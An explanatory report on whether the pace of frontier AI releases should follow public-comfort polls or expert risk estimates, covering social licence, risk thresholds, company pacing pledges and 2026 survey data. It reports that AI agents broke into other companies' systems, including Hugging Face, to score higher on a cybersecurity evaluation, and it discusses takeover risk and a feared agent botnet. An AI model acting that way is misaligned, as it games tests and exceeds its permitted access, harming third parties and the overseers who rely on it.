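# Should the pace of frontier AI deployment follow public comfort or expert risk estimates?

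## What does it mean to pace AI by public comfort or by expert risk estimates?

Companies that build advanced AI systems decide several times a year whether to release a new one. The pace of these releases could follow public comfort, meaning how acceptable people say in surveys they find the technology or the speed of its arrival. It could also follow expert risk estimates, which are specialists' judgements of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and may rest on tests, incident data or forecasts. Either could serve as a pacing signal, a measurement whose results can speed up, slow down or stop deployment. Most measurements don't affect deployment in this way. For example, a company can treat polls about AI as market research and release on schedule whatever the results.

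### Frontier AI, deployment and pace

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and analysing images, rather than a single job. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in roughly this way. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed level of computing power, so which models count as frontier changes as the technology improves.

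A moving boundary suits a scientific survey better than a statute, since a company needs to know before it starts training whether the law will cover the resulting model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) sets a numerical threshold, defining a frontier model as a broad, adaptable model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations. The act also directs state officials to review that definition every year, an acknowledgment that the threshold will become outdated.

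Deployment means making a model available for use, as distinct from training it. Under the California act, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for evaluating or developing the model. A company's internal use of its own model is not deployment, but the act requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use.

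Release and development can move at different speeds, and slowing one need not slow the other. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, takes "pacing" to mean controlling when AIs above a given capability come into existence. Its simplest option would make companies spend all their computing power on serving customers, so capabilities would stop advancing while deployment of existing models continued and perhaps grew. The reverse is just as possible, since a company can keep a model from the public and use it to build the next one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, joined the 2026 calls for a slowdown, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he asked for slower gains in capability and explicitly not for a halt to training.

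Some AI dangers arise before a model is released. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of other companies, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as an autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. A rule about release to customers would not, by itself, have prevented it. The public encounters AI mostly through released products, so its comfort is likely to track the pace of release more closely than the pace of development. Expert risk estimates can cover both if the experts have access to unreleased models.

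### Social licence, from mines to models

A social licence is the informal approval of the people an activity affects, in addition to legal permission. Those people can withdraw it, which might hold back an otherwise lawful activity. The idea has a history in mining. Jim Cooney, then director of international and public affairs at the mining company Placer Dome, used the phrase at a World Bank meeting in Washington in March 1997, according to *The social license to operate* (2019). His point was that a mine needs both a government permit and the support of local communities and their allies, and that a company with only the permit can get stuck in court and be unable to dig, according to CFJC Today's *How social licence came to dominate the pipeline debate in Canada*.

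*Questioning the origin of the expression 'social licence to operate'* (Vanclay, 2026) shows that Cooney did not invent the term "social licence to operate", although many papers credit Cooney with it. A Shell director used it in a speech in June 1996, and the head of an Australian bank used it that August, both as if the audience already knew it. By 1995, a British inquiry into corporate success had already used "licence to operate" in the same sense. Vanclay does not find the originator, but the early uses come mostly from boardrooms and trade associations, and hardly any come from the communities whose approval is at issue.

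Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier later divided social licence into four levels. *Conceptualising social licence to operate* (Stuart, Bond and colleagues, 2023) sets their model beside legal and political licences. At the lowest level, the community withholds or withdraws its licence. At the second, acceptance, people tolerate the project because they regard it as legitimate. At the third, approval, they also find the company credible. At the highest, psychological identification, they trust the company enough to think of the project as partly their own.

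A ladder implies that social licence can be measured, but Vanclay thinks nobody should measure it. Vanclay treats social licence as a metaphor for a relationship that keeps changing, so a measurement at a single moment misrepresents it. Vanclay adds that protest proves there is no licence, but a lack of protest proves nothing either way. This is a problem for anyone who wants to pace AI by social licence, because they would have to measure it. Public comfort is the part of social licence that surveys can measure, and a favourable poll is evidence of tolerance, which is some way below the ladder's upper rungs.

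The sharper criticism is that a company can seek a social licence by managing its opponents while keeping all the power to decide. Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, revisited the mining industry's landmark 2002 report and found that the concept emerged as a response to opposition and a way to keep the industry viable when its neighbours distrusted it. They grant that it raised the profile of social issues inside mining companies, but argue that it produced no shared agenda for development and no way to regain lost confidence. Kemp, Worden and Owen (2016), in *Differentiated social risk*, identify a confusion that makes it easier for companies to use social licence this way. The industry's term "social risk" combines the risk a project poses to people with the risk people pose to the project, and a good public relations campaign can reduce the second without reducing the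 first.

Business writers applied the phrase "social license" to AI. The MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-at-Scale Hinges on Gaining a 'Social License'* based its argument on Clearview AI, a company that collected more than 3 billion facial images from the internet without permission and faced calls for a ban when the practice became public. At Davos in January 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that AI could lose the "social permission" to consume scarce energy unless it improved people's lives, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI* (2026). Like Cooney, he was worried that an industry might lose access to something it needs.

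Owen and Kemp's complaint about mining is now made about AI too. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, reports that communities near planned data centres say companies consult them and then decide as before. It describes engagement as gathering information without sharing power. The mining analogy fits data centres best because they, like mines, have neighbours who can block the road. A frontier model has users in most countries and may affect people who have never used it, so it is much less clear who could grant it a licence or how they would withdraw one.

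### Comfort, trust, use, consent and legal authorisation

People who discuss "public acceptance" tend to conflate five different things: comfort, trust, use, consent and authorisation. When a town pond freezes over, residents may feel comfortable skating on it. They may trust the warden who drills the ice to be competent and to admit a bad reading. They may simply be skating on it already. A parent who has been told how thick the ice is, and is free to refuse, may consent to a child skating. The council may have authorised skating under a by-law. Any of these can occur without the others, as when teenagers skate on ice that frightens them because their friends are already out there.

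AI is widely used even though many people are uncomfortable with its pace. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collected five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Bengio and colleagues had counted at least 700 million people worldwide using leading AI systems every week. Using a chatbot suggests only that it is worth having for that user, in a world where colleagues and competitors have it too. An economist might treat this use as a revealed preference, meaning behaviour that suggests what people accept whatever they tell a pollster, but it is little evidence of whether the same person welcomes next year's model, and no evidence of the views of people who bear the risks without using the product.

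Unlike comfort, trust is always in someone or something. Leibner (2026), in *Trust Is the Missing Ingredient in the AI Revolution*, divides trust into judgements of sincerity, reliability, competence and caring, each specific to a context. For example, someone can fully trust an AI company's engineers but doubt what its executives say about jobs.

Consent requires more than public comfort or expert risk estimates. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Corporate Social License and Community Consent* observes that corporations, when pressed, rarely equate a social licence with a community's consent, because consent would oblige them to supply information, allow time to assess it and treat the community as a partner. Many companies also fear giving a small group a veto, though the Carnegie Council's article of the same title considers this fear unfounded. Surveys of public comfort cannot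 establish whether people have a moral right to refuse the risks of AI. A deliberative poll comes a little closer to consent than an ordinary survey. It surveys a random sample of people before and after they study balanced material, discuss it and question experts, so their final answers are at least informed. However, participants still cannot refuse the risks for themselves or anyone else.

Legal authorisation can be the least demanding of the five. Under the California act, a developer must publish a transparency report before or at release, and a large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. It does not need an official to approve the assessments first. A release can therefore be lawful there even if most people are uneasy about it, distrust the company and have not consented to it.

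### How likely a harm is, and how likely is too likely

Suppose a warden drills the ice on a pond, consults old records and puts the chance of someone falling through on a given afternoon at 1 in 10,000. This is a factual estimate that more drilling could correct. A warden with a long record could also be checked for calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them occurs. Whether 1 in 10,000 is low enough to open the pond is a separate question that more drilling can't settle. Two councillors can agree on the figure and vote differently because one is thinking of children with nothing else to do all winter and the other of the volunteer who would have to rescue anyone who fell through.

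Regulators of older hazards write down their judgement of how much risk is acceptable as a threshold above which an activity may not go ahead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. An engineer can calculate that a plant's risk is 1 in 100,000, between those two levels, but can't determine from that calculation where the levels should be set.

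In a much starker example, the AI Futures Project supposes that assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development runs at full speed, and at about 40% under a strict safety regime that still keeps the United States ahead of China. From this it derives a limit of roughly 1% existential risk per month for each of three companies. Three companies at that limit would accumulate a 40% risk in about seventeen months. The project compares this with the American aviation standard, which allows a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight-hours. An aircraft that flew for a whole month at that rate would run a risk of less than one in a million, so the proposed AI limit is some 14,000 times looser, for a far worse accident. Evidence about how AI systems behave could change the 75% and 40% estimates, but the 1% limit is a choice about how much risk to accept.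 The AI Futures Project calls that limit enormously high in one sense, and defends it by pointing to what a country acting alone could achieve.

Setting a risk threshold involves three value judgements, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024): how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. Frontier developers mostly avoid stating such a threshold. Instead, they commit to extra safeguards once a model reaches a specified capability, or they compare its risk with a baseline such as the models already on the market. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that if the baseline keeps rising, total risk can climb even though each release looks like a small step. Someone has still judged the resulting risk acceptable, but that judgement is harder to find.

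Estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it are not fully separate. The estimate depends on values, because someone must choose which harms to count. AGORA's text of the California act defines a catastrophic risk partly by size, as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. An expert who estimates the probability of "catastrophe" by that definition has accepted the legislature's choice of which harms count. Deciding how much risk to accept also depends on facts, such as how large the benefits are. Even so, expertise makes specialists more likely than most people to be right about the probability, without giving them comparable authority on what risks others should accept. Surveys of comfort combine both judgements in a single answer. A person who is uneasy about AI may think disaster likely, or may think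 it very unlikely but still not worth the risk.

### Where the two signals disagree

With a threshold for each signal, comfort and estimated risk can each be high or low, which gives four combinations.

| | Estimated risk is low | Estimated risk is high |
|---|---|---|
| **Public comfort is high** | Both signals favour release | Comfort favours release, the risk estimate favours waiting |
| **Public comfort is low** | The risk estimate favours release, comfort favours waiting | Both signals favour waiting |

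The council will open the pond if the ice is thick and residents are comfortable, and keep it closed if the ice is thin and residents are nervous. In these two cases, arguing over whether to follow the residents or the warden would be pointless because both lead to the same decision.

Public comfort and expert risk estimates can conflict in two ways, as when a town council decides whether to open a frozen pond to skaters. If the ice is thin but the public feels safe, a council that follows public comfort opens the pond, and someone may drown. A council that follows the warden, who measures the ice, closes the pond and has to explain itself to people who can see nothing wrong. If the ice is thick but the town is afraid, perhaps because a child drowned there last winter, following public comfort means everyone loses a season's skating. Following the warden means opening the pond over the objections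 of the people who live around it, some of whom will have to do the rescuing if the warden is wrong. A rule that allows deployment only if it passes both a risk test and a public-acceptance test would keep the pond closed in both cases. This rule is stricter than either test alone, and when the ice is thick, the extra strictness adds no safety that the warden can measure.

A pond's place in the table depends on where the thresholds are set. If the council tightens its limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, a pond rated at 1 in 10,000 moves to a different column even though its ice is the same. The two signals are also not independent, because a warden's sign reassures people, though mainly those who trust the warden.

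American polls from 2026 show that the public is uncomfortable with the speed of AI, though they asked about AI in general, not about any particular model. When the public is uncomfortable with a model, public comfort and expert risk estimates conflict only if experts place the model's risk below the threshold, because if they place it above, following either one would mean slower deployment.

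## What sets the pace of frontier AI now?

In the United States, the company that builds a frontier model decides when to release it. Expert risk estimates can affect that decision directly, because the company's staff and sometimes outside evaluators test the model first, and a bad result can hold back the release. Public opinion affects the decision less directly, through elections, disputes over where to build data centres, state laws and what customers buy. Competition with other companies and with China discourages delay, whether experts or the public want it.

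### Company safety frameworks

Many frontier developers publish a safety framework that sets out in advance how the company will respond to certain test results. The framework names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with little training to build a biological weapon, and a threshold beyond which ordinary safeguards would be too weak. Staff test each new model for that capability. If the model stays below the threshold, the company can release it as usual. If the model crosses it, the company must first add stronger safeguards, and when those aren't ready, it delays the release or limits who can use the model. The length of any delay depends on how quickly the company can build the safeguards, not on how the public feels about the model.

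Anthropic applied the same principle in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei's follow-up to his September essay, listed steps the company had taken to slow itself down. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, one step was to pause the general release of new frontier models until the company improves its misuse classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous uses of a model. Public access to models that had already been built therefore had to wait for a safeguard to catch up.

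Limiting access is the milder option. Anthropic did this with Mythos, a model that Amodei says showed that frontier AI poses real risks to cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic first gave access only to a small group of trusted partners, such as banks and big technology companies, then added another 150 organisations in June. OpenAI intervened at an earlier stage, saying in August that it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026).

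A company that writes its own thresholds, runs its own tests and interprets the results can also ignore them. In September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings from the company's own specialists months before its models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Outside evaluators make such warnings harder to ignore. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. But Amodei describes the company's latest steps as experiments, so Anthropic remains free to drop them.

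### What the companies' employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the short statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. Because the world does not yet have the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask for a slowdown itself.

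The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who have more influence over the pace than almost anyone. They said they were asking a government to help because each company, and each country, is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

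The statement shows that many people with access to unreleased models are worried, and that they said so against their employers' short-term commercial interest. But it contains no probability of harm and no threshold, so a regulator could not use it to decide whether a particular model should go ahead. The signatories included "society at large" among those who may need to buy time, but gave the public no specific part in deciding when to do so.

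### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Amodei thinks it could outpace people's ability to control the systems if companies leave it unchecked. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He accepts that it did little damage, but argues that a more capable group of agents with similarly bad aims could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gave a timeframe but no probability, so his warning is hard to check or to compare with any risk threshold.

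He also explained why he had not favoured a slowdown in 2023, when others first called for one. Models were too weak then to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers by studying them. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He believes an extra year or two, well spent, could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check its training processes as well as its finished models. Banks already have a similar arrangement with some of their supervisors. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this step on its own and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety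 standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought the most achievable international agreement would be a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and that a speed limit on self-improving AI would be among the hardest to reach.

The November essay turned the plan into five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

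- Companies would assess the risks every time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
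- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model could help to improve future ones.
- The law would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

For the last of these, Amodei suggested blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This would write the central idea of a company safety framework into law and apply it to training as well as release.

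The public has a small part in setting the pace. In September, Amodei said that society must have a say in how AI is used, and that more time for public deliberation would surely be good. He presents that extra time as a further benefit of a slowdown he has already justified on safety grounds. None of his steps or principles would hold a model back until the public has deliberated, let alone reached a conclusion. His "democratic coordination" step involves companies and governments in democratic countries, and citizens would take part by electing those governments.

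Amodei's proposals would also limit how much public discomfort could count. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government be able to block a model over only four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A regulator with that power could not hold back a model on the grounds that most people feared for their jobs or wanted AI to arrive more slowly. The limit is sensible because a government able to block any unpopular model could also block one whose maker had angered the president. For jobs, Amodei proposed other measures, such as wage insurance and tax incentives for employers to keep their staff, which might soften the effects of a release but would not delay it.

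### The White House accord and the antitrust suit

President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of the September essay. He called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that won't happen, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026) reports that he also said whoever wins with AI wins, and that he didn't want to give up the American lead over China. Calling the warnings exaggerated disputes the risk estimate, but the objection about China concerns what the country would lose by slowing down, and someone could hold it while thinking the danger is real.

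On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new official term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor should repeat that check, and a board committee should oversee everyone involved. These controls could produce better risk estimates and make them harder to hide. But they don't set a level of risk at which a company must stop, or give anyone outside the company the power to make it stop.

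The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Discussion of the public at the signing was mainly about winning people over. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In August, the administration had met the leading companies to clear up confusion about how it would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the rules stayed out of public view, which annoyed smaller developers. Without seeing the rules, the public could not judge whether it was comfortable with them.

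Companies that want to slow down together also face antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back what they offer. Amodei said in September that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

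The subscribers are also members of the public, and their suit makes it riskier for companies to agree on the slower pace that most Americans say in polls they want. A company can still slow down by itself without breaking antitrust law, but that choice puts it at the greatest competitive disadvantage.

### How public opinion reaches the companies

Elections are the most powerful route, but a slow one. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters showed they are "unhappy about AI". The law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. However, the publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026)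 that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Because people also vote on other issues, from taxes to war, a change of party is weak evidence of how fast they want AI to arrive.

Parthasarathy expects the new Congress to concentrate on national security and on AI systems that break into banks and governments. These are mostly dangers that specialists test for, rather than the ones candidates campaigned on. Even a popular bill might fail. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house. Parthasarathy is more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen that their inaction hurt them.

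Opposition to data centres can have a more immediate effect. Without new data centres, a company has less computing power to train its next model and serve existing customers. But a town can't single out dangerous models by refusing a data centre, and the company may build elsewhere. Amodei thinks the hostility is largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties about AI. If he is right, companies can calm a local dispute without addressing its cause. For example, Anthropic has promised to cover the electricity price increases its data centres cause and the power lines and substations they need, which would help with worries about bills but not about jobs.

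States can legislate while Congress is deadlocked. California's transparency act has counterparts in New York and Illinois, and Anthropic supported all three. Some provisions of the Californian and New York laws apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare. These laws help outsiders see how a company judged a risk, but they don't give the public a say in the judgement. States could go further unless a federal law overrides theirs. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, at least for frontier models.

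Companies get their quickest feedback from purchases, but buying a chatbot does not show that someone is comfortable with AI's pace. Amodei argues that market forces can still reward caution. His main example is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some applicants praise the practice because they want the job, which would mislead rival companies about how much it matters. Most of the people sending this signal are skilled AI workers, so their views count as expert opinion rather than public opinion.

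### Competition between companies and with China

Anthropic's delays show how much competition limits even a company that wants to slow down. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei had recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

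That is plausible. According to Parekh's summary, Amodei observes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that is three months ahead could lose about half its lead in a six-week delay, and might lose much of the rest if it observed a 90-day wait alone. A legal requirement would put each company at far less of a disadvantage, because its American rivals would have to wait as well. It would also address the danger that one reckless company can pose to the public however careful the others are, which no voluntary step can solve.

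Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened on the day it announced the delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been public for less than two weeks, but it suggests that a short delay need not frighten shareholders.

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, who Amodei says are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. If every new model had to wait 60 to 90 days, and progress stopped during each wait, two or three models would use up a six-month lead. The real loss would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime. Amodei would protect the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off Chinese access to data centres outside China, and guarding models against theft. He also thinks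 that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. Trump's objection is strongest if China can get around those controls.

Critics doubt Anthropic's position for opposite reasons. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei's proposals would concentrate technological and economic power in Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks the company has sped up the race by trying to lead it, because its rivals copy its speed as well as its safety practices. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

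Expert concern has delayed frontier AI, but AI-assisted research can quickly make up for the delays. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that speed, seven weeks of work would yield about as much progress as thirteen weeks without AI, enough to make up for a six-week delay.

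## How is public comfort with AI measured, and what does it show?

Most researchers measure public comfort with AI through ordinary surveys, and a few use deliberative polls. In surveys, most Americans and Britons say that AI is moving too fast. Deliberative polls have mostly asked how people want AI to behave or where they would accept it, and participants tend to become more favourable to AI but more demanding about safeguards.

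### Is AI moving too fast?

In September 2026, the month Amodei first called for a slowdown, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% thought too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too quickly".

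The centre interviewed people online and by phone over five days. It drew them from a panel that NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruits by random selection, so people can't sign themselves up. The margin of error was plus or minus 2.9 percentage points, which accounts for chance in who was sampled but not for the effect of the question's wording.

Other pollsters also found majorities for "too fast" in 2026. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Fox News poll from January, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) covers February. YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI for the Economist in early May, asked a similar question three weeks later, and published another result in July. In the table below, the "no opinion" column is the share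 left after the three answers, and the last column excludes those people.

| Poll, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No opinion | "Too fast" among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, early May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| YouGov, late May | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
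| YouGov, July | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% | 71% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

The share of Americans saying "too fast" fell from 71% to 65% between the two May polls, probably because of a small difference in the questionnaires. The early May answers add up to 100%, which suggests that the poll had no "not sure" option, whereas about 12% of people gave no opinion in the later one. Among people who did give an opinion, the share saying "too fast" rose slightly. A regulator that slowed AI releases whenever more than 70% of the public said "too fast" would have slowed them in early May and stopped slowing them three weeks later.

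The table shows no clear trend over the year. That is a little surprising, since OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during the summer and the heads of AI companies began calling for a slowdown. A shift of a few points could still have occurred, because differences between pollsters would hide it.

Results for smaller groups are less reliable. In late May, YouGov found that 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace of AI was about right, compared with 18% of older people. In September, however, people under 30 were more worried than people over 60, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Young adults may have changed their minds over the summer, or the two polls may have reached different kinds of young people.

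### Americans' views of AI are getting worse

Americans' opinion of AI worsened between 2025 and 2026, though their discomfort with its pace may have held steady. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%, reversing two years of improvement. The rise was steepest among people aged 18 to 29, from 36% to 47%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

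The share of Americans who say AI is harmful on balance depends on the answers they can choose from. Gallup found 39% when it let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% did. Quinnipiac found 55% when it asked people to choose between harm and good, though it also asked about their own lives rather than society. The change over time is more reliable than either level, because each pollster repeated its own question a year later and both found that opinion had moved in the same direction, by 8 and 11 points.

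Much of the public's pessimism about AI is about work. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, up from 73% a year earlier. Quinnipiac found a larger increase, from 56% to 70%, though only 30% of employed people worried that AI might make their own job obsolete. People who expect job losses may want AI released more slowly, but they may equally want retraining or better unemployment pay, so a worsening opinion of AI doesn't necessarily mean growing demand to slow it down.

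### Britain, Brazil, India and China

British opinion on the pace of AI is almost identical to American opinion. Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights surveyed British adults in December 2025 for *UK Compass*, with an effective sample of 2,774. They found 65% thought AI was developing too fast and 2% too slowly, while 69% were concerned about its future and 19% excited. The research also tested political messages about AI, so its sponsors had an interest in what moves opinion. However, YouGov collected the data and weighted it to match the adult population.

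People in some other countries view AI more favourably than Americans do. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that in October 2023, before taking part in a deliberative poll, 78% of Brazilian participants said AI had a positive impact, compared with 50% of American participants.

The best comparison of countries comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), which reports an experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each person saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and chose the one they preferred. The proposals varied at random in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. This random variation lets the researchers separate the effect of each feature. Choosing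 between proposals also makes people weigh things they might want against each other, whereas an ordinary poll lets them favour both safety and innovation.

Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China. Yet Chinese respondents were among the most supportive of regulating AI, so people who support regulation do not always put safety ahead of innovation.

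These differences make it hard to set the pace of deployment by public comfort, because companies release the same model in many countries at once. A pace that suits people in India could be too fast for people in Germany, and a company could satisfy both only by staggering its releases.

### What a survey answer can hide

Some people who answer a survey question have never thought about it before. The political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, many switched sides between interviews, apparently at random. In 1964 he argued that these people had no real opinion and made up their answers on the spot. Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes.

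Polls about AI seem likely to collect many non-attitudes, which are answers people make up on the spot because they have no settled opinion. In Quinnipiac's poll, 19% of adults said they knew hardly anything about AI. But non-attitudes can't explain why so many people say AI is moving too fast. If most respondents were guessing, about as many would say "too slow", yet polls repeatedly show at least seven people saying "too fast" for every one saying "too slow". Concern also isn't limited to people who know little about AI. Half of those who told Quinnipiac they knew a great deal about it were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything, although people may overrate their own knowledge.

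Non-attitudes would be a bigger problem if pollsters asked about a particular frontier model. Most people have an impression of AI, but few could say whether a company's next model has adequate protection against misuse, which is the question a pacing signal has to help answer. When someone says "too fast" about AI in general, they may be thinking of deepfakes, a chatbot their child uses or an office that stopped hiring, and delaying one model might not help with any of these.

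Wording can also make the majority look larger or change what it means:

- Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, while 23% wanted it quickly even at the price of mistakes. There was no middle option, and few people will speak up for mistakes.
- Quinnipiac asked whether AI was moving faster than people had expected, and 51% said yes. This sounds like a complaint about the pace, but someone who is delighted by the progress could give the same answer.
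- Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, found that 80% of Americans would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% would rather have speed. The question mentions a cost, which is an improvement, but it doesn't say which rules or how much slower.

Poll sponsors may choose wording that suits them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or opposed it altogether, while only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. "Proven safe" is an attractive condition, but it may be impossible to meet. The 64% also combines people who would accept superhuman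 AI if it were proven safe and controllable with people who would never accept it.

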